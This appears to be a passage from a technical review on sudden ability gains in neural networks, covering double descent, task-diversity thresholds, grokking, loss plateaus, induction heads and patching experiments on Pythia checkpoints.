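| 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 |

This is double descent. Near 10,000 prompts, Γ has just enough entries to fit every training answer exactly, including the noise. Someone who tested only 9,900 and 11,000 prompts might report a sudden new ability, although the network had done fairly well with 9,000. Penalizing large entries in Γ reduces the peak. Yue Lu and colleagues think the peak is unlikely when a model trains on fresh data throughout, as language models mostly do.

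Some steps in their derivation are plausible but unproved, though simulations at d = 100 supported the results. They also trained ordinary transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80. The number of prompts at the peak should grow as d². The fitted exponents were 2.13 and 2.08 for networks with two and three full blocks, but only 1.66 for a network with softmax attention alone. In the two-block network, the gap curves for different d roughly coincided when plotted against κ, and the gap approached zero somewhat below κ = 1.

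*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends this kind of theory to answers that depend nonlinearly on the weighted sum. Greater task variety again narrowed the gap, mainly by improving performance on new tasks when the network could adapt its internal features. A network with fixed features also lost some accuracy on the training tasks.

### The task-diversity threshold in larger transformers

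Yue Lu and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). In that experiment, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on regression prompts with d = 8 and up to 16 examples, then compared the networks' answers with those of the ideal memoriser and the ideal solver. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the memoriser. With more training tasks, they began to do much better than the memoriser on new tasks.

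Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold much higher, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. They defined it by the effect of training on more prompts from the same list, which made the network more like the memoriser below the threshold and more like the solver above it.

The linear theory would put the threshold for d = 8 at eight tasks, at least 2,000 times lower than in the larger transformers. The two thresholds are defined differently, but a more basic reason for the gap is that linear attention has too few parameters to store a long list of tasks and compare the examples with each one. A full transformer can do this, so it can still memorise when the training tasks cover every direction. Its threshold therefore depends on coverage, as in the linear model, and also on how strongly training favours memorising.

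Other results from Raventós and colleagues fit this reading. The threshold was only about 2,900 tasks in a smaller, four-layer transformer, and it generally rose with depth and width. Stronger weight decay lowered it. So with 5,000 training tasks, further training would push the smaller transformer towards solving new tasks and the larger one towards memorising, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

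The threshold may also depend on how long training lasts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes the claim that networks above the threshold move only towards the solver. In its experiments, they moved closer to both the solver and the memoriser, and in some cases faster towards the memoriser. With enough training, networks that seem to be above the threshold might therefore end up memorising.

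*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by attributing one threshold to learning speed and another to network capacity. The components that solve new tasks form at about the same time whatever the number of tasks, while memorising takes longer when there are more tasks to store. Suppose solving takes 10,000 steps to learn and memorising takes 20 steps per task. The network could then memorise up to 5,000 tasks in 100,000 steps, and up to 50,000 in 1,000,000 steps. But if it has room for only 20,000 tasks, longer training will not raise the limit above 20,000. A report of a threshold should therefore state both the training length and the network size.

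### How the task-variety model could fail

Linear attention keeps the multiplication of pairs of tokens, which is central to transformers, and the distinction between recalling a known task and working out a new one. It drops softmax, multiple layers and words. It also has no counterpart to an induction head, which in its standard form needs at least two layers. All its tasks have the same form and are equally common, whereas the tasks implicit in web text range from translation to arithmetic, and some are far more common than others. Nobody knows what value d should have for such text, so the theory does not yet give the number of tasks a language model needs.

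The theory predicts that training on many tasks is not enough if they cover too few directions. Suppose d = 100 and the training list contains 1,000 tasks that all use the same 50 directions. Then κ is 10, but the network should still fail on tasks in the other 50 directions. If linear attention solved those tasks, the explanation would be wrong. If only full transformers solved them, the theory would still hold for linear attention but would not explain how the transformers generalise.

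The corresponding experiment for a language model would hold the amount of text constant and vary the number of different tasks in it. Performance on unfamiliar tasks should depend strongly on the number of tasks. If it depended only on the amount of text, the number of training tasks could not explain why in-context learning appears.

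## Explaining sudden improvement during training

A single network can also improve suddenly partway through training, even though its size, data source and loss function stay the same. Such a jump is easier to study than one between models of different sizes, because researchers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, every few hundred steps and look inside it before, during and after the change. They often find that something inside the network had been changing steadily while the score stayed flat.

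### A plateau from two multiplied weights

The smallest example is a network with two weights, u and v, which multiplies its input by one and then by the other. Training should make the product a = uv equal to a target s. If it reduces the squared error ½(s − uv)² in very small steps, the weights change over time t as

du/dt = v(s − uv), dv/dt = u(s − uv)

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

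da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Nam and colleagues' equation for a single skill has the same form. The table gives the results for s = 1, and adds a network with a single weight w, for which dw/dt = s − w:

| Network | Time to reach half the target | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, starting near 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two weights, product starting at 0.0001 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Two weights, product starting at 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

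The rise takes equally long in all three cases. Multiplying two weights only adds a wait before the rise, and a long wait makes the rise look sudden. The loss function never changes. The wait occurs because training starts close to u = v = 0, which is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Each tenfold reduction in the starting product uv lengthens the wait by 1.15 units of time.

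At t = 2.3, halfway through the shorter wait, the product has grown a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. The quantity ln(a/(s − a)) rises in a straight line throughout. It is an example of what researchers call a progress measure, an internal quantity that changes gradually before a visible jump and predicts it.

### How a transformer learned modular addition

The two-weight network has nothing to memorise, so it would do equally badly on training and test data until it improved on both. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, a network improves on the training data first and on new examples only later.

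In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer during this delay. The network added numbers modulo 113, so the right answer was the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (100 + 50 gives 37). It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and quickly got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

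The finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is right and smaller otherwise.
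4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is too high by 8 scores only 1.4.

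Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this algorithm by removing frequencies from its outputs. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They then applied the same method to earlier checkpoints to get two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed, so it is low if the network relies on memorised answers.

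| Phase | Epochs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply |

The network therefore spent about 8,000 epochs building the algorithm before the test loss changed. Meanwhile, the memorised components still interfered with its answers to new sums. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed them. In these experiments, networks without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok.

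### Late feature learning

Weight decay cannot be the general cause of grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weights grew during training instead of shrinking.

They attribute the delay to a slow change in the network's features, the intermediate quantities from which it computes its answer. Early in training, a network may be "lazy", which means that its output f for an input x is nearly a linear function of its weights w:

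f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the starting weights and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. In this regime, training adjusts how the network combines its starting features but barely changes the features themselves. The network can often fit the training examples this way, but if its starting features suit the task badly, it will get new examples wrong until it enters a "rich" regime, in which the features adapt to the task.

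In a simple regression problem, a lazy network can need far more examples to generalise than one that learns features. The target is ½(β · x)², where x is a list of D numbers and β is a fixed direction. Each neuron has a response of h + εh²/2 to its weighted input h, so ε determines how well the starting features suit a squared target. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, or 5,000 if D = 100 and ε = 1. A network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. With a training set between these two sizes, a network can generalise only by learning features, and it will grok if it learns them late. In the experiment, the network began by fitting a linear function, which made the test loss rise. Its weights began to align with β only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs.

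Kumar and colleagues also changed the delay directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the data, so the features hardly change. On the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, an α of 0.15 almost eliminated the delay, and larger values lengthened it. In a separate experiment, they kept the inputs the same but made up labels that varied in how well they suited the starting features. The network generalised at once when the match was good, after a delay when it was poor, and never when it was very poor.

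*Position* treats grokking as the result of a bad starting point. Scaling down the starting weights or scaling up the targets can remove the delay. In the two-weight example, however, smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau. Changing the starting scale is therefore an easy way to find out which kind of delay a network has.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this account does not say how long the delay will be. Later work gives part of the answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase, in which the network approaches the lazy solution, and a slow drift towards the rich one. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for the delay under weight decay. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of the memorising and generalising solutions. A logarithm is plausible because weight decay shrinks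 weights by a constant percentage per step. But weight size may not cause the delay in other settings. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear.

### A switch between two states

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares grokking to water vapour turning into liquid. In a first-order transition such as this, a system has two distinct states, and a small change in conditions makes the second as favourable as the first.

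One analysis adds random noise to training and calculates which weights a network is likely to have once it has trained long enough for their distribution to settle. Before the transition, a typical neuron's weights fluctuate around a state that contains nothing specific about the target. At a critical amount of data or noise, a second state appears in which a neuron's weights match the target. The network then enters a mixed phase, with some neurons in each state, like droplets in vapour.

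The network's error can fall gradually even though single neurons change suddenly. As more neurons match the target, the remaining error shrinks, so the other neurons are pushed less strongly toward the target. For addition modulo 401, Rubin and colleagues calculated that the mixed phase would begin when the noise variance fell to 0.227 and end at 0.175. The error would fall by about 30% over that range. At the start of the mixed phase, the slope of the error curve would therefore change abruptly, but the error itself would not jump.

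Rubin and colleagues tested a related model, whose target has a linear and a cubic part, on ensembles of 200 networks. The smallest networks had 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 training examples. As they scaled up the networks and data together, a sharp threshold for learning the cubic part developed at a noise variance of about 0.18. This is better evidence of a transition than one steep curve, because finite-size scaling involves checking whether the change gets sharper as the system grows. The networks also learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, where a lazy network would have needed about 500,000.

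The theory is less informative about the delay. It describes networks that have finished training and has no variable for training time. Its calculations also replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. Zhilin Zhao sketches a version in which two minima trade places as training proceeds, but this is an analogy, and nobody can use Rubin and colleagues' equations to predict when a jump will occur.

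### Telling the two theories apart

The two theories can both be right, because one describes the path of training and the other its eventual result. They differ most clearly in what they predict for experiments like these:

- **Changing only the starting weights.** The lazy-to-rich theory predicts a different delay. The first-order theory predicts the same final state, provided that training lasts long enough.
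- **Starting from both solutions.** An investigator could train one network that has memorised the examples and another that already generalises, using the same data and noise. Near a first-order transition, both could stay as they are for a very long time. If the delay is only slow feature learning, the first should gradually come to resemble the second.
- **Looking at neurons partway through.** A first-order transition should produce two separate groups of neurons with few in between. Rubin and colleagues also describe a gradual form of feature learning, in which all the neurons shift together.
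- **Repeating the run with many seeds.** If random noise has to push the network from one state to the other, waiting times should vary widely. A steady drift should take a similar time in every run.

The experiments with α favour late feature learning as the explanation for the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. It is not yet known whether a first-order transition also contributes to the delay. Bi and colleagues found evidence of a transition in modular addition but could not determine its type. They point out that neither a delay nor a sharp reorganisation implies a first-order transition, and they cite a rival view that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass.

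The order of training examples can matter just as much. In an experiment in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network that received its examples in a fixed, regular order began to generalise in the first epoch. With a random order, the network memorised the examples and still could not generalise after 5,000 epochs. Order cannot explain the delay that Nanda and colleagues observed, because their network processed all its training examples at once in every step.

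### Grammar in a masked language model

Sudden improvement during training also occurs with ordinary text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on Wikipedia and books. BERT is a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps in all three runs.

Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention and accuracy on BLiMP over this period. Syntactic attention is the tendency of some attention heads to focus on grammatically related words. For example, to predict "nests" after "builds ugly", one head might attend to the verb and another to the adjective. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one paired with it. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of the drop in loss, and accuracy on BLiMP began to climb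 soon afterwards. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

To date a jump, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in the curve f, which is the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose a model scores 20, 22, 24, 55 and 58 at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. The bend is at the third checkpoint, where the gain per interval rises from 2 to 31. The formula always returns a time, even for a nearly straight line, so it can locate a jump but not show that one occurred.

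The order of events suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability, but both might depend on something else. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatically related words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the models were tested after further training.

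| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the penalty, neither syntactic attention nor grammatical ability had a clear jump. This is much stronger evidence than the order of events alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar, but the average score does not support a claim that strong. Guessing would get 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. Its loss was also worse overall, which could account for some of the decline in grammar. The model rewarded for syntactic attention was no better at grammar than the normal one, and across seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did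 not correlate with grammatical ability, so perhaps a model needs only a certain minimum.

The penalty's effect also depended on its timing. Under the penalty, the loss had an earlier sharp drop at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty before that drop slightly improved the model, though the advantage faded with longer training. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models, and lifting it much later left the model unable to develop the usual burst of syntactic attention. Intervening at one point in training may therefore mislead researchers about what a component does at another.

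### Hidden progress on a plateau

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), Gopalani, Lubana and Hu trained a small BERT model to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. During a long plateau, the model only copied its input. It then suddenly began to compute the missing values, with no change in the training procedure.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for the cause using simpler tasks. In the main task, a one-layer transformer received 16 numbers and had to repeat the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input starting 5, 9, 14 required an output starting 5, 14, 6. Every batch was new, so the transformer could not memorise a training set.

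During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, which was the easy part. Elsewhere it mostly repeated itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were identical to the token that followed. Its internal representations of different positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly parallel. A network learning to add numbers of up to four digits had a similar plateau, during which it got only the final carry right.

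The task determines where the network should attend for each sum, which is to the positions of the two numbers involved. Gopalani and Hu's progress measure is the share of total attention, in absolute value, that falls on these positions. It rose gradually from nearly 0 to nearly 0.8, and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed.

They then changed the network's attention during training. Multiplying attention to the right positions by 10 made the network learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. They also copied the embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained network into a new one and trained only the remaining layers, and the plateau disappeared. Copying the layers after attention did not help. This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck in this task.

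Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention is slow to learn. Escape from a saddle is an obvious possible explanation, since attention multiplies several sets of weights together. A network could also escape a series of saddles, with the loss dropping after each. However, Gopalani and Hu note that existing proofs that transformers do this assume a simplified form of attention and starting weights close to zero.

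The same collapse occurs early in the training of full language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between representations started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements show that the collapse is common, but not that a particular ability appeared when it ended.

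*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports an abrupt change in vocabulary during the training of a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The change came as the model moved from fragments to whole words. It was visible when plotted against training time on a linear scale, but it did not show up in the training or validation loss.

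Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, just as exact match requires every token to be right. If accuracy per letter rises from 60% to 90%, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 8% to 59%. Steady improvement in spelling could therefore make the vocabulary change quickly while the loss changes smoothly. The study's other statistics also describe the words in the model's output, so their agreement does not independently confirm an internal change.

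### From a jump to an explanation

Developmental interpretability is the study of how abilities form during training. Kendiukhov (2025) surveys the field in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. To explain a jump, Zhilin Zhao recommends identifying the visible event, tracking hidden variables, writing simplified equations for them, and testing the equations by intervention. The equations should predict both when the jump occurs and how the hidden variables change before it.

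One simple form for such equations has a fast variable u and a slow variable v:

du/dt = f(u, v), dv/dt = εg(u, v)

In grokking, u could be the fit to the training data and v the quality of the features. If ε is 0.01, the features take roughly a hundred times longer to change than the fit. The main studies each complete some of the steps:

| Study | Visible event | Hidden variable | Equations that predict the time of the jump | Intervention during training |
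|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Drop in test loss | Restricted and excluded loss | No | Changing weight decay |
| Kumar and colleagues | Drop in test loss | Match between features and target | No | Changing the output scale |
| Chen and colleagues | Rise in BLiMP accuracy | Syntactic attention | No | Penalising or rewarding it |
| Gopalani and Hu | Drop in loss | Attention to the right positions | No | Strengthening or weakening it |

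The two-weight example would have a "yes" in the fourth column, but in realistic networks nobody knows in advance which variables belong in the equations.

### Choosing the measure after the jump

The greatest danger in this method is that an investigator who already knows when the jump happened will look for something that changed just before it. Suppose someone tracks 500 internal quantities over 100 checkpoints, and each changes most sharply at a random time. About 25 of them will do so in the five checkpoints before the jump, even though none is related to it.

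Restricted loss has a milder version of this problem. Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have calculated restricted loss while the network was still training. They also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated in any few frequencies. This second measure doesn't require the finished network, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. They acknowledge that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come.

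A measure that works for one task may also fail on another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that concentration in a few frequencies tracks grokking well in modular addition, but that multiplication needs a different measure, based on the balance between sines and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even for addition, networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some components win out because of lucky starting values. If starting values decide which frequencies win, the frequencies from one run may be useless for tracking another.

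Measures that come from the task are safer than measures fitted to the finished network. Gopalani and Hu could work out the right attention pattern from the definition of the sums, and Chen and colleagues used an existing method to compare attention with standard grammatical relations.

Wherever the measure came from, the investigator should use one run to fix both the measure and the value that counts as a warning, then test them on other runs. Of the 25 chance matches above, only about one would also precede the jump in a second run, and a third run would probably eliminate it. New seeds do not remove every coincidence, because if the learning rate changes at the same step in every run, some internal quantities may change with it each time. A stricter test is to change when the jump happens, for example by changing the output scale or the starting weights, and check whether the warning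 shifts by the same number of steps.

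## Finding the mechanism and testing it by intervention

An internal quantity that changes just before a jump may be unrelated to the jump. To find out whether a component produces an ability, researchers disable the component in a model that has the ability, or copy its activity into a model that lacks the ability, and measure what happens.

### Four requirements

Zhilin Zhao calls an ability mechanistically emergent if

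A_s = Φ(H_s) + a remainder that vanishes as s grows

where H_s is an internal mechanism in the model of scale s and Φ converts the state of that mechanism into a score. The mechanism in large models must also differ in kind from the one in small models. Zhao asks for four pieces of evidence:

- a simple internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability;
- an ablation that removes the ability;
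- a patch that restores it;
- a reduced mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

Ablation means disabling a component, for example by setting its output to zero. Patching means recording a component's activity in one run and inserting it into another. In an example from Kendiukhov's review, researchers record a component's activity while a model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then insert that activity while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris, the component has a causal role in recalling the location.

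Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.05 just before a jump and 0.90 just after. Disabling one component in the later model lowers the probability to 0.10, while disabling a random component of the same kind leaves it at 0.88. Patching the first component's activity from the later model into the earlier one raises the earlier model's probability to 0.80, which closes 88% of the gap, or (0.80 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05). Together these results would be strong evidence that the component matters.

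Either test can also miss a real mechanism. Disabling one component has no effect if another can do the same job alone. When the job requires both components, patching only one of them doesn't restore the ability. Investigators therefore have to test groups of components as well as single ones.

### How an induction head works

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At every position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position up to that point to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

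weight on position j = e^(score j) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all available positions)

The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights. With scores of 3, 0 and 0, for example, the weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the output comes almost entirely from the first position. The weights for all positions in a prompt form the head's attention pattern.

An induction head works together with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Ms Lopez sang. Ms" and each word or full stop is one token:

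| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head | Matches a query for "preceded by Ms"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms | none | no |
| 2 | Lopez | preceded by "Ms" | yes |
| 3 | sang | preceded by "Lopez" | no |
| 4 | . | preceded by "sang" | no |
| 5 | Ms | preceded by "." | no |

At position 5, the induction head's query matches the key at position 2, so the head copies the value from there. This makes "Lopez" the more probable next token. This also works for a name that never appeared in the training data.

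The standard induction circuit needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head has already added. The previous-token head doesn't help with copying on its own, and the induction head needs it to find the right position. This dependence could make the ability appear suddenly, much as the product of two small weights stays near zero until both have grown.

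### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Kendiukhov reports that, of the 34 models they analysed, every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 at all model sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the right token's typical probability is about 1.5 times higher late in the text than early on.

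Induction heads formed during the same period. Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so the identification did not depend on the score the heads were meant to explain. This meets the first requirement, although the heads appeared too close to the jump to be of much use in predicting it.

Ablation gave causal evidence in small models, where disabling induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence in 2022 was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tested the models on artificial sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to do part of the task. Disabling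 the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture rather than restoring the ability by patching, a test at least as informative about timing. They let each key include information from the preceding token, so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

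*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports a simple equation that uses batch size and context size to predict when induction heads will form, regardless of model size. Whether they form also depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training text.

### Counting transitions in a Markov chain

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a task in which the ideal use of context is known. A Markov chain produces a sequence of symbols in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. Every training sequence came from a different chain, so the transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself:

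probability that j follows i ≈ (times j followed i) ÷ (times i occurred with a successor)

During training, the transformers went through three phases. For the sequence A B B B A B B A, the corresponding methods make these predictions:

| Phase | Method | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat all symbols as equally likely | 50% |
| 2 | Count symbols | 5/8, or 63% |
| 3 | Count what followed A | 2/2, or 100% |

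An ideal predictor would be less certain than the prediction in the last row, because the sequence has shown what follows A only twice. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, it would give B a probability of 75%. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the trained networks came close to ideal performance.

The networks moved rapidly from counting symbols to counting transitions. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler method may delay the better one, perhaps because it already removes part of the error. One can test this with chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run. Counting symbols is almost useless on these chains, so networks should learn to count transitions sooner.

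This study is strong on the first requirement and makes progress on the fourth, since its theory explains how the layers interact to produce the phases. Its evidence comes mainly from training curves, changes to the data and mathematical analysis, so ablation and patching would strengthen the case for specific heads. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* notes that the study assumes unlimited data and does not test how well the networks perform when the distribution of chains changes.

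Other theoretical work studies harder versions of the problem. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) analyses how a transformer with two attention layers learns chains in which each token depends on several previous ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads emerge later when contexts are longer, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the right position among many.

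### Dating abilities in fifty language models

Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues used patching to study when abilities emerge during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026). They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart after the first 512 steps and end at step 143,000.

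Each ability was represented by one prompt with one right next token. The four tasks were:

- copying a string that appeared earlier in the prompt;
- completing "atten-" with "tion" after an earlier "attention";
- continuing a numbered list;
- identifying an indirect object, as in choosing "Mary" when John gives something to Mary.

Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as having the ability if the right token was its most probable continuation at the last checkpoint. They used binary search to find the first checkpoint that answered correctly, which took about eight checks instead of 154. If a model was wrong at step 40,000 and right at step 41,000, they dated the ability to step 40,500. This method assumes that a model keeps the ability once it has gained it, which they confirmed.

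On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared earlier on average in larger models, but at widely different steps among successful runs of the same size. The seed therefore also affects when an ability appears.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This score is continuous, so a pass mark did not cause the rise, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt it was. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the 1,000 steps between these checkpoints cover about 2 billion tokens, nearly as many as the entire change that Olsson and colleagues observed.

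### Patching attention into the previous checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it. For each attention head, they took the attention pattern that the later model produced on the prompt and imposed it on the earlier model, which kept its own values and all its other weights. They ranked the heads by how much this swap raised the probability of the right token, then patched up to 16 of them together.

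Patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads generally recovered more. In the copying task, two of the heads changed from nearly uniform attention to attending mainly to one token, which was the previous token for one head and the token to copy for the other. In the indirect-object task, one head's attention moved from "John" to "Mary".

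This is good evidence for the third requirement. The earlier model could already turn the right attention patterns into the right answer, so attention was the missing part at that point. The experiment does not show how long the other parts had been ready, but patching the same patterns into checkpoints from much earlier in training could.

The patch also comes from a model that already has the ability, working on the same prompt. If the pattern points to "Mary", it gives the earlier model the location of the answer, and the model only has to copy it. Imposing the copying pattern also bypasses the previous-token head that normally helps produce that pattern. A stricter test would choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure the effect on others, with a control that points the same heads to a wrong name.

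Sixteen heads is about 4% of the 384 in the largest model, but two thirds of the 24 in the smallest. The second requirement is also unmet. Baherwani and colleagues call their method a causal ablation, but it inserts new patterns into the earlier model. The reverse experiment would put the old patterns back into the later model and check whether the ability disappears.

They used single prompts because different examples of the same task emerged at different times. In a check on several copying examples in the 410-million-parameter models, two examples shared about six of their top 16 heads on average. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads, was 0.23, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads. In one seed, however, the overlap was only 1.4 times the random level. The heads seem to belong partly to a general copying mechanism and partly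 to the particular example.

### When attention patterns are hard to learn

In ordinary text, nobody knows the full attention pattern that a task requires, so Baherwani and colleagues designed two artificial tasks for which they knew it.

The linear-map task starts with a row of S random bits. Each output bit is the parity of s of them, as in multitask sparse parity. The s positions differ between output bits but stay fixed throughout training. With S = 16 and s = 3, a one-layer transformer's loss had long plateaus followed by sudden drops, and each drop came from learning one output bit. During one drop, two heads went from attending everywhere to attending to the right positions.

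Success depended on both context length and sparsity, the share of positions that matter:

| Input bits (S) | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 8 | Learned at every sparsity |
| 16 | Hardest when about half the positions matter |
| 32 | Almost never learned, except when one position or all of them matter |

One reason is the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The number of patterns is not the full explanation, since there are only 496 ways to choose two positions out of 32.

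In the cellular-automaton task, each cell in a row has one of four colours, and a rule determines its next colour from the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. The transformer had to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. Although the required pattern was always the same three neighbouring cells, longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells a four-layer transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours had little effect on the plateau unless it made the task too hard to learn.

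Adding a bias towards the right positions removed the long plateaus in both tasks. In the automaton task, the plateau then lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. These results confirm that finding the positions was the bottleneck, and extend Gopalani and Hu's earlier result to tasks where researchers can vary the difficulty.

More attention heads also helped, possibly because each head is another chance to find the pattern. But more layers made the linear-map task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps. A larger model therefore does not always learn an attention pattern faster. These experiments show what moves the threshold, but they do not provide an equation for predicting when a Pythia model will learn to copy, so the fourth requirement is only partly met.

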